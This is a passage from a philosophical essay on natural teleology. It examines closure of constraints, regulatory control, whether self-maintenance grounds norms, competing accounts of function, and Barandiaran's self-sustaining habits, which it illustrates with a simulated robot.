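In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, and rivers feed lakes and seas, whose water evaporates and forms clouds. Each stage keeps the next one going and so, indirectly, itself. The philosopher Georg Toepfer accepts that such natural cycles are purposive. Mossio and Bich can't easily agree, because purpose would then no longer distinguish organisms from the water cycle.

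Their reply relies on the distinction between processes and constraints. Rain turns into a river rather than channeling its production. Clouds, rain and rivers are all stages of a process, like A and B in the definition. The constraints on that process include the ground and its slope, which the cycle did not make. Rivers do cut their beds, but Mossio and Bich argue that water would still circulate if no river had ever altered the ground beneath it.

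This is convincing for the water cycle as a whole but less so for a single river. A riverbed channels the water from day to day, and over centuries the water cuts the bed and keeps it open. Without the bed, the rain would still reach the sea, but that river would not exist. The river therefore has a structure that its own flow helps to maintain, so it is more like the whirlpool than the water cycle.

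### Flames, hurricanes and convection cells

When someone heats a thin layer of liquid from below, heat at first passes through it without visible motion. Once the bottom is hot enough compared with the top, the liquid organizes itself into regular cells, with warm liquid rising in some places and cool liquid sinking in others. Like flames and hurricanes, these convection cells form by themselves and last only while energy flows through them.

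Theorists disagree about whether such patterns help to maintain themselves. Bickhard thought that the candle flame does. The philosopher Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo argued that the pattern produces at least one of the constraints that maintain it. In a convection cell, that constraint would be the pattern of flow, which determines where each bit of liquid goes next. Others reply that the heat, the liquid and the shape of the dish already determine everything that happens. On their view, the pattern is an attractor, a state towards which the system tends, and not an additional cause that pushes the liquid there.

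Mossio and Bich left open whether flames, hurricanes and convection cells constrain themselves, although they had argued elsewhere that such systems do. They concede that if so, these systems have intrinsic goals, at least minimally. But they stress that each system would have a single large-scale constraint, its parts would have no functions, and outside conditions would still determine most of its behaviour.

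The concession is more damaging than Mossio and Bich suggest. By definition, a closed set has at least two constraints, so a hurricane with only one doesn't have closure. But the premise of the argument for goals was that a system's activity helps to determine its own conditions of existence, regardless of how many constraints it has, and a single self-made constraint would satisfy that. If this is enough for a goal, closure isn't necessary. Otherwise, they need to explain why several constraints that maintain one another give a system a goal when one that maintains itself does not.

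García-Valdecasas excludes these systems for a different reason. He holds that they tend to produce entropy as fast as they can and so use up the differences in energy or material that drive them. *Teleodynamics*, a short introduction to the theory he favours, gives the example of a whirlpool in a bathtub, which ends itself sooner by making the water drain faster. Organisms are supposed to do the opposite. But yeast is an organism, and in a vat of grape juice it turns sugar into alcohol until it has run out of sugar or poisoned itself. A convection cell can last as long as the heater beneath it stays on. So whether a system exhausts its supply depends largely on where the supply comes from.

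### Catalysts that produce one another

García-Valdecasas's chemical counterexample is a ring of three molecules in which A catalyses the production of B, B the production of C, and C the production of A. He used it against autopoiesis, arguing that only the lack of a boundary keeps the ring from counting as autopoietic, which he found arbitrary. The ring fits the closure of constraints even better, because that definition doesn't require a boundary. A catalyst is a standard example of a constraint, each molecule depends directly on another, and the ring can't be split into smaller closed sets. Yet few people would say that a beaker containing these molecules has a goal.

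Mossio and Bich knew of no clear example of a closed chemical network outside biology, apart from theoretical models. They expected that any real one would have to be so complex that it would be at the "edge" of biology, and they would then accept that it has goals. This is a prediction about chemistry, since the definition doesn't require more complexity than the ring has. Kauffman mentions that chemists had already made a short strand of DNA that joins two half-strands into a copy of itself, which is in effect a ring with one member. Adding two more members might be very hard in the laboratory, but it isn't obvious that goals would appear at that step.

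García-Valdecasas also objects that the ring benefits nothing. The molecules of A that it produces are not the ones it started with, and he regards the "set" and the "type" of molecule as mere abstractions. This objection would also apply to bacteria, because the enzymes a bacterium makes tomorrow won't be the ones it has today. Montévil and Mossio say that a cell replaces single enzymes but repairs its population of enzymes. If a population is too abstract to benefit from anything, then so is the bacterium's population of enzymes. However, the bacterium has a membrane that holds its population together, whereas only the glass holds the molecules in the beaker together.

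García-Valdecasas takes his own proposal from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, and the two later presented it together in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas 2023). Its model is the "autogen", a hypothetical ring of catalysts with a by-product that assembles itself into a shell, as the coat of a virus does. The shell forms fastest where catalysis is fastest, so it tends to close around the catalysts and stop them from using up all the raw material. If the shell breaks open where raw material is available, catalysis starts again and builds a new shell, or possibly two. Catalysis and shell formation therefore both support and limit each other. García-Valdecasas thinks the beneficiary is the whole that this arrangement preserves.

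The autogen has an advantage over the ring because it makes the boundary that holds it together. But not much happens inside while the shell is closed, so it can be as inert as the marble. It is also unclear why the autogen would have a beneficiary if a closed set of constraints doesn't. If a beneficiary is whatever persists because of the process, a closed set that repairs itself has one too. If a beneficiary must be something for which things can go well or badly, preserving a whole isn't enough by itself to make the autogen one.

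### Ecosystems

Plants feed animals, and fungi and bacteria break down dead matter into nutrients for plants. In a 2014 paper, Nei Nunes-Neto, Moreno and Charbel El-Hani argued that ecosystems realize closure of constraints. *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* applies the idea to the planet's biogeochemical cycles. Mossio and Bich had no objection in principle. If an ecosystem realizes closure, they said, it has its own maintenance as a goal in the same sense that an organism does.

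Montévil and Mossio's definitions may be stricter than this suggests. They describe a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks depend on one another, but other processes follow the hunting, so the cooks' dependence on the hunters is presumably indirect. The direct dependences are within each person's body, and the group can be split into several closed sets, one for each person. Much the same seems true of a meadow, where the rabbit needs the grass, but its own enzymes carry out the last steps in turning grass into rabbit tissue. By that reasoning, many ecosystems would fail the third condition for closure, although Montévil and Mossio mention ecosystems as a possible higher level of organization.

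### Bich's move to regulatory control

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Leonardo Bich (2024) concludes that the account he and Mossio published ten years earlier was too permissive, because it gave no clear reason to exclude hurricanes or ecosystems. He also finds it too narrow, because it left out most of what biologists mean by purposeful behaviour, which involves acting differently in different circumstances.

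Cells don't run all their enzymes all the time. They break down glucose for energy when their energy is low, divide only at certain moments, and make only some of their possible proteins at once. Bich's *Biological Organization* (2024) gives the example of the bacterium *Synechococcus*, which both photosynthesizes and converts nitrogen from the air into a usable form. The oxygen from photosynthesis is toxic to the enzyme that converts nitrogen, so the bacterium photosynthesizes by day and converts nitrogen by night, using an internal clock that switches different genes on. Even with all the right enzymes, it would damage itself if it ran both processes together.

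Bich therefore adds regulatory control to closure. An ordinary constraint, such as a simple enzyme, channels a process whenever the raw materials are present. A regulatory constraint acts on other constraints, and helps maintain the system by changing what they do in response to the state of the system or its surroundings. A kinase, for instance, can switch other enzymes on or off when it meets a signal molecule.

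Suppose the invented cell also has a second transporter, for a different raw material, and a control protein that activates it when the first material runs low. The control protein changes which transporter works, without transporting anything itself, so the cell can keep its membrane intact by another route. This supplies the plasticity that closure alone lacked, and the cell now meets both clauses of the amended criterion. Bickhard's switch between swimming and tumbling and Di Paolo's adaptivity had played a similar role in their theories. Bich's version is more specific, because the controller belongs to a closed organization that produces and maintains it.

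The revision changes several of the disputed verdicts:

| Case | Closed set of constraints? | Regulatory control? | Goals in 2014? | Goals in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cycle | No | No | No | No |
| Flame, hurricane or convection cell | No, one constraint at most | No | Minimal, if it constrains itself | No |
| Ring of three catalysts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ecosystem | Possibly | Not shown | Yes, if closed | Not as described so far |
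| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bich excludes flames and hurricanes because a system with only one constraint has no division of labour, so no part of it can control another. The ring of catalysts has several constraints but nothing that regulates them, so it fails by the same standard. He leaves open whether ecosystems qualify, since nobody has shown that they could not have regulatory control.

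Bich also leaves open how much regulation is enough. He requires specialized control components but gives no minimum for how specialized they must be. Kauffman's 2003 paper describes an imaginary molecular agent made of short DNA strands, with fuel molecules that drive their copying. The spent fuel speeds up the copying as it accumulates, and the fresh fuel slows down the reaction that replenishes it. If such simple feedback counts as regulation, a chemist could add something similar to the ring of catalysts, and the old dispute would arise again.

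A second difficulty comes from Bich's distinction between having a goal and actively pursuing it. On his account, closure establishes the goal and regulation enables the system to pursue it. But then the ring of catalysts' lack of regulation would show only that it doesn't pursue its goal, not that it has none. Bich says that in living systems the two can't be separated, because a cell's closure would not last without regulation. That doesn't help with the ring, which isn't alive. To exclude it, he has to make the ability to pursue a goal a condition of having one. This is a reasonable requirement, and Nagel's criterion already included something like it, but it means that closure alone no longer establishes a goal.

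Javier González de Prado and Cristian Saborido went further in a 2023 paper, which Bich discusses. They considered regulators apart from the organization that contains them, and argued that regulation is purposive in itself because a regulator selects among the possible states of what it regulates. If they are right, purpose doesn't require closure. Bich replies, drawing on Jonas, that a feedback mechanism taken alone can serve a purpose, but only an organization that produces and maintains the mechanism can have one. Jonas said the same about the torpedo, though Bich can define much more exactly what the torpedo lacks. This definition helps to establish whether a given device lacks it too, but adds no new reason to think that a device that lacks it can't have goals of its own.

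## Whether continued existence sets a standard of success

It is a causal fact that an organism's constraints maintain one another and that the organism would die without them. Mossio and Bich also treat what a system must do to survive as a norm, a standard by which its activity succeeds or fails. They need some norm, because anything with a goal can fall short of it. But it is doubtful that "this system ought to do X" follows from "this system would cease to exist unless it did X".

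### What a heart is supposed to do

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, took this step in a theory of function. They wanted the statement that hearts are for pumping blood to explain why hearts exist, and also to set a standard that a bad heart fails to meet. On their definition, a part has a function if and only if:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system.
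2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it makes several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. A flame fails the third condition because it has only a single pattern, but that condition applies only to functions. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues used "closure" more loosely than Montévil and Mossio later did, and they counted flames as closed. On their account, a flame therefore has norms even though its parts have no functions.

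Proponents of the organizational account derive norms from a self-maintaining system's dependence on its own activity. They think this dependence makes the activity matter to the system itself. They write that the system "must" behave in a specific way because "otherwise it would cease to exist".

People can survive the loss of some functional parts, such as their eyes. To account for such parts, some organizational theorists introduce "regimes of self-maintenance", the various organizations that a member of a class can adopt without dying or leaving the class. When someone's eyes fail, the regime that relied on sight ends, and the person finds other ways to get food and move about. A heart is different because every human regime requires one. But this solution weakens the argument that continued existence sets a standard of success, because when the eyes fail, only a way of being organized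 ceases to exist. A tadpole that becomes a frog also gives up one regime for another, and nothing has gone wrong. So the end of a regime isn't enough to make the loss of sight a failure.

Broken parts raise another difficulty. A part that no longer contributes does not meet the first condition, so by the definition it has no function, and it is hard to see what it is failing to do. Mossio and colleagues answer that functions belong to types of part within a class of systems. A stopped heart is dysfunctional because hearts pump blood in systems of that class. The standard then depends on a comparison with other members of the class as well as on what this body needs.

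### From "would" to "ought"

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, accepts that an organism would cease to exist if its parts stopped working, but denies that any norm follows from this. He first compares the organism to rain, which wouldn't occur if the sun didn't warm the sea. The sun even qualifies as a constraint, because the rain doesn't alter it. Yet few people would conclude that the sun ought to warm the sea, or that its function is to do so.

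An obvious reply is that rain does nothing for the sun, whereas the parts of an organism depend on one another. Corti therefore writes out the argument for mutual dependence. One constraint enables the process that produces a second, and the second enables the process that produces the first. If either process stops, both constraints disappear. These premises are all causal, so a conclusion about what either constraint *ought* to do goes beyond them. Mutual dependence doesn't turn the conditions for a system's existence into standards, though it does show that some of them lie inside the system.

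Corti thinks the same gap explains some well-known counterexamples. Justin Garson has suggested that a panic attack can be a closed and differentiated organization. The argument from existence would then apply to the attack's parts just as it does to a heart and lungs, but it would be odd to say that those parts ought to keep the attack going.

Changing the meaning of "exist" doesn't help. If it means coming into being, the claim is that a part ought to work because otherwise it would never have been produced, which is still a causal claim. The same is true if it means persisting, whether the part or the whole organism persists. Corti also considers a more abstract reading, on which nobody could *conceive* of the part outside its place in the closed network. That may be true by definition, just as nobody can be a wife without a spouse, but such definitions only govern how people use words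 and set no standard for how an enzyme should work.

A defender might appeal to explanation instead. Pumping blood explains why the heart is there, so perhaps we can reasonably regard pumping as what the heart is supposed to do. Corti replies that this explanation, too, only cites causes. He makes the same objection to theories that derive norms from natural selection, since selection is also a causal process.

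Corti suggests that the argument seems natural partly because people already think of a living thing's existence as good. If so, this judgement supplies the norm and needs its own defence. He also attributes the argument's appeal to the verbs used to state it. "The system must do something in order to exist" sounds like a description of someone with a plan, but in this theory it means only that some causes help to sustain others.

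Corti is right about the derivation. The facts establish only that if the donkey is to go on living, its heart must pump, and that if it is to die within minutes, its heart must stop. Closure supports both conditionals equally. A defender could answer that the donkey favours the first, since it resists dying and does nothing to resist living. This is a better argument, but it relies on how the animal counters disturbances. That is goal-directedness in Nagel's sense, and a thermostat has it too, since it resists one outcome and not its opposite.

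Corti proposes that theorists stipulate the connection by defining what a part ought to do as its contribution to the closed organization. They would justify this definition by how much it helps them explain. He compares it with Millikan's theoretical definitions, which work roughly like a chemist's definition of water as H₂O. He leaves open how objective the resulting norm would be. Whether a heart contributes to circulation would not depend on anyone's opinion, but theorists would be choosing to call the lack of a contribution a *failure*.

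Physiologists can probably define success as continued existence simply because the definition is useful, but this gives much less support to the self-maintenance condition. If usefulness is enough to set a standard, an engineer can equally stipulate that a torpedo succeeds when it hits its target. Anyone who claims that *only* self-maintaining systems have goals of their own would need a reason to prefer one stipulation to the other.

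### A norm that only rules things out

Barrett objects that even if survival does set a standard, the standard is purely proscriptive, in that it rules out states in which the system couldn't go on and treats all others as equal. A well-fed dog stays alive whether it sleeps or chases a ball, so by this standard neither is better. Barrett doubts that such a norm could "scale up" to explain enjoyment or creativity, or could treat growth as anything but an accident.

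Enactive writers might point to adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect and counter its own drift towards the limits of survival. *The enactive naturalization of normativity* (Mojica, 2021) describes a view on which living agents distinguish events by whether they are better or worse for maintaining their own precarious identity, so the standard is a matter of degree.

Barrett thinks adaptivity doesn't solve the problem, because an adaptive system aims only to restore its viability. If it reorganizes itself in a way that suits it better, that is luck, because it was never aiming at a new version of itself. Since Di Paolo's definition requires regulation only near the limits of viability, Barrett also infers that whatever an animal does safely within those limits isn't strictly behaviour.

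The grading could be extended to safe states by ranking them by their chance of survival. Suppose a young fox has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the afternoon if it stays in the den and 99.98 per cent if it plays outside. The standard now ranks one viable state above another, but it ranks the den first every time, and play is a mistake by this standard unless it improves the fox's chances later. Graded regulation therefore answers the complaint that survival provides no guidance, but the guidance it provides is always to reduce the risk of death.

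For a bacterium, continued existence may be the only standard of success. Animals pose a greater difficulty, mainly for the content reading, which says that every intrinsic goal must serve the system's upkeep. On the bearer reading, a fox that maintains itself may also have goals unrelated to its upkeep, such as playing a game. But survival then doesn't determine whether the game goes well or badly, so defenders of the bearer reading need another standard for it.

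### Earlier hearts and earlier heartbeats

The organizational account was also meant to define functions without appealing to evolutionary history. Mossio and colleagues repeat Bickhard's objection that functions defined by past selection have no causal effect. Artiga and Martínez argued in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* (2016) that the same objection applies to the organizational account.

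One objection to the 2009 definition concerns traits that benefit the next generation. A donkey's semen does nothing to keep the donkey alive, so it seems to have no function on that definition. The same goes for the calls by which greylag geese stop their young from trying to fly too early. To solve this problem, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed in 2011 that parent and offspring together form a larger self-maintaining system. Semen helps to maintain that system, which in turn produces semen.

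Artiga and Martínez reply that no particular semen helps to produce itself. Earlier semen helped to produce the donkey that now produces semen. So the present semen has its function because of what earlier semen did, as etiological theorists say. One could avoid this conclusion by treating all the semen in a lineage as a single scattered object, part of which exists now and part of which existed long ago. Artiga and Martínez call this "outlandish", since a donkey would then have a different heart from its father but the same semen.

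They then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts have also kept the lineage going, and the lineage has produced today's donkey hearts. They see no principled reason why the larger system should fix the function of semen but not that of hearts. If it fixes both, a heart has its function because of what ancestral hearts did, regardless of what that heart itself does.

In their reply, *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) agree that a function explains a part's existence by its effects, but they deny that the effects must lie in the past. In their example, a heart helps to maintain the lungs, which a moment later help to maintain the heart. Strictly, this is a chain from the heart at t₁ to the lungs at t₂ to the heart at t₃. It becomes a circle only if one leaves out the times and treats the heart at t₁ and t₃ as the same heart. A part's function is its position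 in the resulting diagram, which has no order in time. A part could even have a function that it performs only once in the history of life. The larger system of parent and offspring is also a repeating pattern of dependence, and they insist that it is not the lineage.

However, the events in a diagram still happen at particular times, even if the diagram leaves those times out. A heartbeat at noon can help explain why the heart still exists at five past, and Mossio and Saborido accept forward-looking explanations of this sort, but it can't explain why the heart exists at noon. That explanation has to cite earlier beats. Artiga and Martínez are therefore right that an effect explains a part's present existence only through earlier instances of the effect.

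Their extension from semen to hearts is less secure, because a heart helps to maintain itself and semen does not. The earlier instances can therefore be beats of the same heart a few minutes ago, whereas the etiological account requires the hearts of other animals, now dead. Mossio and Saborido come close to accepting the scattered object for semen. They count semen from different generations as the same functional trait, but leave open whether "same" means one thing or one type of thing.

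### A duplicate with no past

Bickhard's chance lion can show where the accounts part. To keep to one animal, suppose that a donkey forms by chance and matches a donkey in a nearby field molecule for molecule. Its heart starts to beat at once. Whether the heart has the function of pumping blood depends on the account and on the time:

| Time | Etiological account | Organizational account, counting only past beats | Organizational account, abstracted from time |
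|---|---|---|---|
| The instant the donkey forms | No | No | Yes |
| An hour later | No | Yes | Yes |
| In its distant descendants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the etiological account, the duplicate's heart, like the lion's, never acquires a function, but the hearts of the duplicate's descendants do, once enough generations have survived because their hearts pumped. Mossio and colleagues predicted such disagreements in 2009. They would attribute a function to a part that contributes to the body's basic organization even if selection never favoured it, and the duplicate's heart is an extreme example of such a part.

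The two organizational columns differ only about the first instant. Mossio and Saborido say that describing closure takes time, because an observer has to see the pattern repeat, but that having a function does not. On this view, the duplicate's heart has a function as soon as it occupies its place in the network, although nobody could yet confirm it. But the function then depends partly on what happens next, or would happen. If the duplicate fell apart before its first heartbeat, there would have been no closure for the heart to belong to. This is a little strange but not absurd, since whether a spark started a fire also depends on what happens afterwards.

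Malfunction is harder to account for. If the duplicate forms with clouded eyes and finds its way by hearing from the start, then on the etiological account its eyes do not fail, because they have no function. Mossio and colleagues can say that the eyes are dysfunctional, because they group systems by organization and not by descent, so the duplicate can belong to the class of donkeys. But the duplicate's own organization has never used sight, so the verdict that its eyes fail depends on its resemblance to animals with which it has no connection. Mossio and colleagues also admit that the context determines how the class is defined, which again raises Corti's doubt about how objective the standard is.

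### Starting from goals instead

The philosopher of biology Denis Walsh avoids the step from existence to norms by starting with goals. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, explain that his ecological view relies on three connected notions: an organism's goals, its repertoire of things it can do, and its affordances, the features of its surroundings that help or hinder it in reaching its goals. Walsh defines an agent, without mentioning self-maintenance, as a system that can adjust which part of its repertoire it uses in response to its affordances.

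A cheetah chasing a gazelle is the example in Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. The cheetah turns left because the gazelle did, and if the gazelle had gone right, the cheetah would have gone right. More generally, suppose that a system does A in order to reach goal G in circumstances C. Then, other things being equal:

- If reaching G in different circumstances had required B instead of A, the system would have done B.
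- If the system had had a different goal that required B, it would have done B.

Researchers can test such claims by changing the circumstances and watching how the system responds. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli*, for instance, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. White blood cells chase bacteria much as a cheetah chases a gazelle, though they engulf the bacteria to protect the body rather than to feed themselves.

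This also provides a standard. Given the goal and the circumstances, some actions are necessary, and a cheetah that turns right when the gazelle turns left has done the wrong thing. We don't need a premise about the cheetah's existence, because having a goal already implies that the cheetah can fail to achieve it. But the standard applies only to means, so it doesn't imply that the cheetah ought to catch gazelles at all. It also doesn't restrict what goals can be about, so Barrett's complaint doesn't apply.

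The organizational account explains why a thing exists by what it does. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that this works poorly for actions. A heart lasts for years, partly because of its effects, but a cheetah's turn to the left is over in a moment, and none of its effects keep it in existence. We usually need to explain why the cheetah turned left and not right, and its goal explains that directly.

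The drawback is that Walsh assumes some physical systems have goals, which is what Moreno and Mossio try to explain. Walsh's defenders compare agency to the viscosity of a fluid. Physicists can use honey's viscosity to explain how it flows without describing its molecules, and biologists can likewise use a cheetah's goal to explain what it does without describing its cells. Fulda concedes that this does not explain how agency fits among physical causes.

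A guided missile shows why the omission matters. If the aircraft had turned left, the missile would have turned left too, so the missile satisfies the first of the two conditionals, just as the cheetah does. Fulda accepts that missiles and thermostats are purposive, but says that their designers determined their goals, whereas an organism's goals are "intrinsically determined" by the organism. Nobody could detect this difference by watching the chase. Something besides the pattern of behaviour must therefore make a goal the system's own, and the ecological view needs either an account of organization or a substitute for one to explain what that is.

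Nahas argues instead that an agent pursues a way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over the whole life cycle. A salmon's spawning fits into such a life even though it kills the salmon. A missile has just one activity, which doesn't amount to a way of life. But this criterion leaves unclear how many activities are enough, or why fitting together should make them the system's own.

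Fulda thinks the organizational approach can be combined with Walsh's, and so do Nahas and Sachs. Nahas and Sachs point out that organizational theorists try to explain purpose, while Walsh uses it to explain other things, such as how organisms' flexible responses affect their evolution. Fulda proposes that biologists first identify agents by their behaviour and use goals to explain that behaviour, then ask what physical organization makes it possible. He favours closure of constraints as the answer.

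Under this division of labour, closure is a hypothesis about how agents work. Fulda describes agency as a "universality class", a pattern that systems with different inner workings can share. If so, closure might be only one way of producing that pattern. A defender of the self-maintenance condition can reply that closure is necessary for a goal to be the system's own, though not for the pattern of behaviour. But the defender must then show that keeping itself in existence gives a system a stake in its goals, and the argument that "otherwise it would cease to exist" doesn't show this.

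## Goals that do not serve survival

After laying her eggs, a female *Octopus hummelincki* guards them, eats less and less, and dies once the young have hatched. An experiment that Jerome Wodinsky published in *Science* in 1977 suggests that she dies because of her optic glands, two small hormone-producing organs near the brain, and not simply from exhaustion. When he removed the glands from females that had already spawned, they stopped guarding their eggs, began to feed again, grew, and lived much longer.

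Such goals are awkward for the content reading, which requires every intrinsic goal to help maintain the system that has it. Mossio builds this reading into a definition of agency, by which a system is an agent if its own organization enables its behaviour and the behaviour helps to maintain that organization. By this definition, an octopus acts as an agent when she catches a crab but not when she drives a fish away from her eggs, although both take the same sort of flexibility.

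Other cases are just as hard to reconcile with the view that genuine goals depend on self-maintenance. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed stinger catches in the skin and tears out part of her abdomen, killing her. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death over demands that included the right to wear their own clothes. Staying up to finish a proof won't kill a mathematician, but the proof does nothing for her body.

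A defender of the content reading could try to treat some of these cases as failures. In *Mental Life*, a set of slides for a classroom debate, Barandiaran (2007) describes a mutant bacterium that swims down the sugar gradient and asks students whether its behaviour is as intentional as that of a normal one swimming up. The mutant can reasonably be said to get something wrong, because its switch works backwards and it will starve. But brooding is normal for the octopus, and her glands are working as usual. The prisoners could have eaten at any meal, but by their own standard eating would have been the failure.

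The defender could also look for indirect survival benefits. Proofs earn mathematicians a salary, and the prisoners may have hoped to win and live. With enough ingenuity, one can probably connect almost any goal to survival. But a mathematician with a guaranteed income for life would still want to finish her proof, so the salary doesn't explain why she is working on it.

### Parent and offspring as one system

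In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) offered a reply that covers reproduction. They were writing about functions, and wanted to explain how semen can have a function although it does nothing to maintain the body that produces it. The philosopher Craig Delancey had concluded that there must be two kinds of function, one for traits that sustain an organism and another for traits that help it reproduce.

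Saborido and colleagues thought one kind was enough, because the same problem arises within a single life. A donkey continually replaces its matter and looks very different from the foal it once was. If each change produced a new system, today's heart would be maintaining tomorrow's system, and nothing would ever maintain itself. They argue that we treat the foal and the adult as one system because each stage passes its organization on to the next through an unbroken material connection.

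Reproduction also involves such a connection, since part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring's. Saborido and colleagues therefore count parent and offspring as two stages of one self-maintaining organization, which semen helps to maintain. They say that whether a biologist follows one animal or two generations is only a question of "zooming".

An argument from chemistry supports the view that self-maintenance usually takes the form of reproduction, at least in very simple systems. A network that produces its own components shrinks and falls apart if it loses them faster than it makes them. If it makes them faster than it loses them, it grows and eventually divides. It stays the same size only if the two rates match, which is unlikely.

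Christensen and Bickhard had assigned reproductive functions to the species, and Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form. Saborido and colleagues avoid this objection because their larger system consists only of a particular parent and a particular offspring, with matter passing between them. They are attracted to the idea that ecosystems also maintain themselves, but they don't need it here.

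The octopus fits this account well. By guarding her eggs, she helps maintain an organization that includes her and her young and that produced her optic glands. The bee fits less easily, because most workers have no offspring. But each worker is a queen's daughter and so is materially connected to her, and a sting that drives off a bear protects a queen who will lay the eggs of more workers.

It does not cover the prisoners, the mathematician, or parents who wear themselves out for an adopted child. These parents do what other parents do, and for the same reasons, but no part of their bodies became part of the child's. *Conserving Functions across Generations* extends heredity beyond genes to any constraint that the closed organization conserves across generations, which might include some of what parents teach. It would still be odd if who conceived a child determined whether caring for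 that child was a person's own goal.

### Whose goal is it?

Even for the octopus, an account of functions does not yet explain goals. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goal of its own. If the octopus contributes to the larger system as a heart contributes to an animal, then protecting the young is the larger system's goal, and she merely has a function in it. The reply would then save the content reading by denying that the goal is the octopus's own.

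A defender can answer that the octopus is a stage of the larger system, not one of its organs. A thirty-year-old woman who saves for retirement has that goal herself, although the benefit goes to a later stage of her life. Perhaps the octopus, too, is looking after a later stage of the organization she belongs to.

Unlike the stages of one life, parents and offspring exist at the same time, and they can want incompatible things. A mother dog pushes a pup away while the pup keeps trying to suckle. If mother and pup are one system, that system is trying both to continue and to stop the feeding. It is much simpler to say that each animal has its own goal. Saborido and colleagues mention that parent and offspring may be alive together. This doesn't matter much for functions, because milk feeds the pup whatever either animal is trying to do, but it matters for goals, because a goal has to belong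 to something in particular.

Changing how much we count as the system causes trouble for the same reason. The octopus's fast destroys the system if we count only her, but is part of how it lasts if we also count her young. Saborido and colleagues say that the choice depends on what a biologist wants to explain. That's fine for functions, but an intrinsic goal was supposed to belong to the octopus regardless of what anyone wanted to explain.

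### How exercise keeps a habit going

In the 2007 slides, Barandiaran proposed that behaviour in the service of metabolism "might be insufficient, even unnecessary" for intentionality, the directedness of behaviour or thought towards something. One case he gave students to debate was a cat sitting beside an invisible source of radiation. The radiation is slowly destroying the cat's body, but arguably it means nothing to the cat. If so, something can affect an animal's survival without mattering to the animal. Barandiaran thought that intentionality required a different kind of self-maintenance, in which behaviour sustained itself in a lifelike way. He called this "mental life" and developed the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Mental life. A naturalized approach to the autonomy of cognitive agents* (Barandiaran Fernandez 2008).

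Habits are the basic unit of this theory. Suppose someone walks to work by the same route every day and turns left at a bakery. Each walk strengthens the brain connections that link the sight of the bakery with the turn, which makes the turn more likely the next day. If the person stops going that way, the connections weaken. The behaviour thus maintains the connections that produce it, and it would stop without them.

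Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a path across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, and the worn strip attracts more walkers. They stress that a habit depends on the environment as well as the brain. If a building site blocks a street for long enough, a walker's habit of using it disappears, even though nobody has intervened on the walker's brain.

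To study such habits, they simulated a robot with two wheels and two light sensors, in an arena with a light at the centre. Its two sensor readings and two motor settings, each scaled from 0 to 1, define a point in a four-dimensional space. As the robot moves around the arena, its controller leaves "nodes" in this space. Each node records the robot's position in this space and how its readings and settings were changing. When the robot later comes close to a node in this space, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before and draws them towards the recorded state.

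Each node has a weight, w, which starts at zero and changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d, where d = 2/(1 + e^(1000r²)).

Here r is the distance between the node and the robot's present state. When the robot is exactly at the node, r is 0 and d is 1, so the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. Far from the node, d is almost 0, so the weight falls by about 1 per unit of time. The weight stays constant when r is about 0.054, roughly a twentieth of the full range of one sensor. If the robot were always either exactly at the node or far from it, it would have to spend a tenth of its time at the node to keep the weight steady. A node that the robot hasn't revisited for 1,000 units of time counts for about 15 per cent as much as a new one.

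Egbert and Barandiaran first had other programs drive the robot for 100 units of time while the controller laid down nodes. One program steered towards the light, another approached it with a wiggle, and a third steered away. Then the controller took over. Every 50 units, Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place and randomized its motor settings. Robots that had learned to approach the light generally kept approaching it, with the wiggle if they had learned one, and those that had learned to avoid it kept avoiding it. The behaviour lasted longer than its original nodes would have remained effective without reinforcement.

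They also tried a robot with no training, whose controller started with 5,000 randomly generated nodes. It settled into a few repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one of these, it kept moving around the light in a square with rounded corners. Not every habit lasted. In another run, a robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached unfamiliar sensor readings and switched to a different pattern.

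The trained habits come surprisingly close to meeting the amended criterion, because they resume from different starting points and exercising them helps to sustain them. But only the habit maintains itself, since the robot has no battery to run down and no body to repair. Light neither helps nor harms the robot, so either approaching or avoiding it can become a lasting habit. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that a habit can even harm the organism that has it, and smoking is a familiar example.

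Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, accept that a single habit is not enough for genuine goals. They compare it to a riverbed cut by its own water, and say that a habit on its own is more like a parasite than a subject. The concession is sensible, since few people would say that a river has goals.

### A web of habits

The proposal is about whole networks of habits. In *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno argued that a system is cognitive because of how its internal processes are organized, and that this organization adapts to preserve a web of sensorimotor structures. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) compared a network of habits to a cell. A cell survives only within certain limits of temperature and pressure, and a network of habits survives only if its habits don't undermine one another too badly. Staying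 out late, for example, may do someone's body no harm but make it impossible to keep up a habit of writing before breakfast. On this view, an act can be good or bad for a way of life regardless of its effect on the body.

Barandiaran and Rama arrange goals in levels, with the upkeep of the whole network of behaviour at the top and bodily movements at the bottom. Each goal in between is a means to one above it. If every means to a goal fails, that goal fails too, and the agent has to find another way to reach the goal above it. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop doesn't have the right brand, but a café does. The drink relieves thirst, but it also stands for comfort, nostalgia and the sort of person the drinker is.

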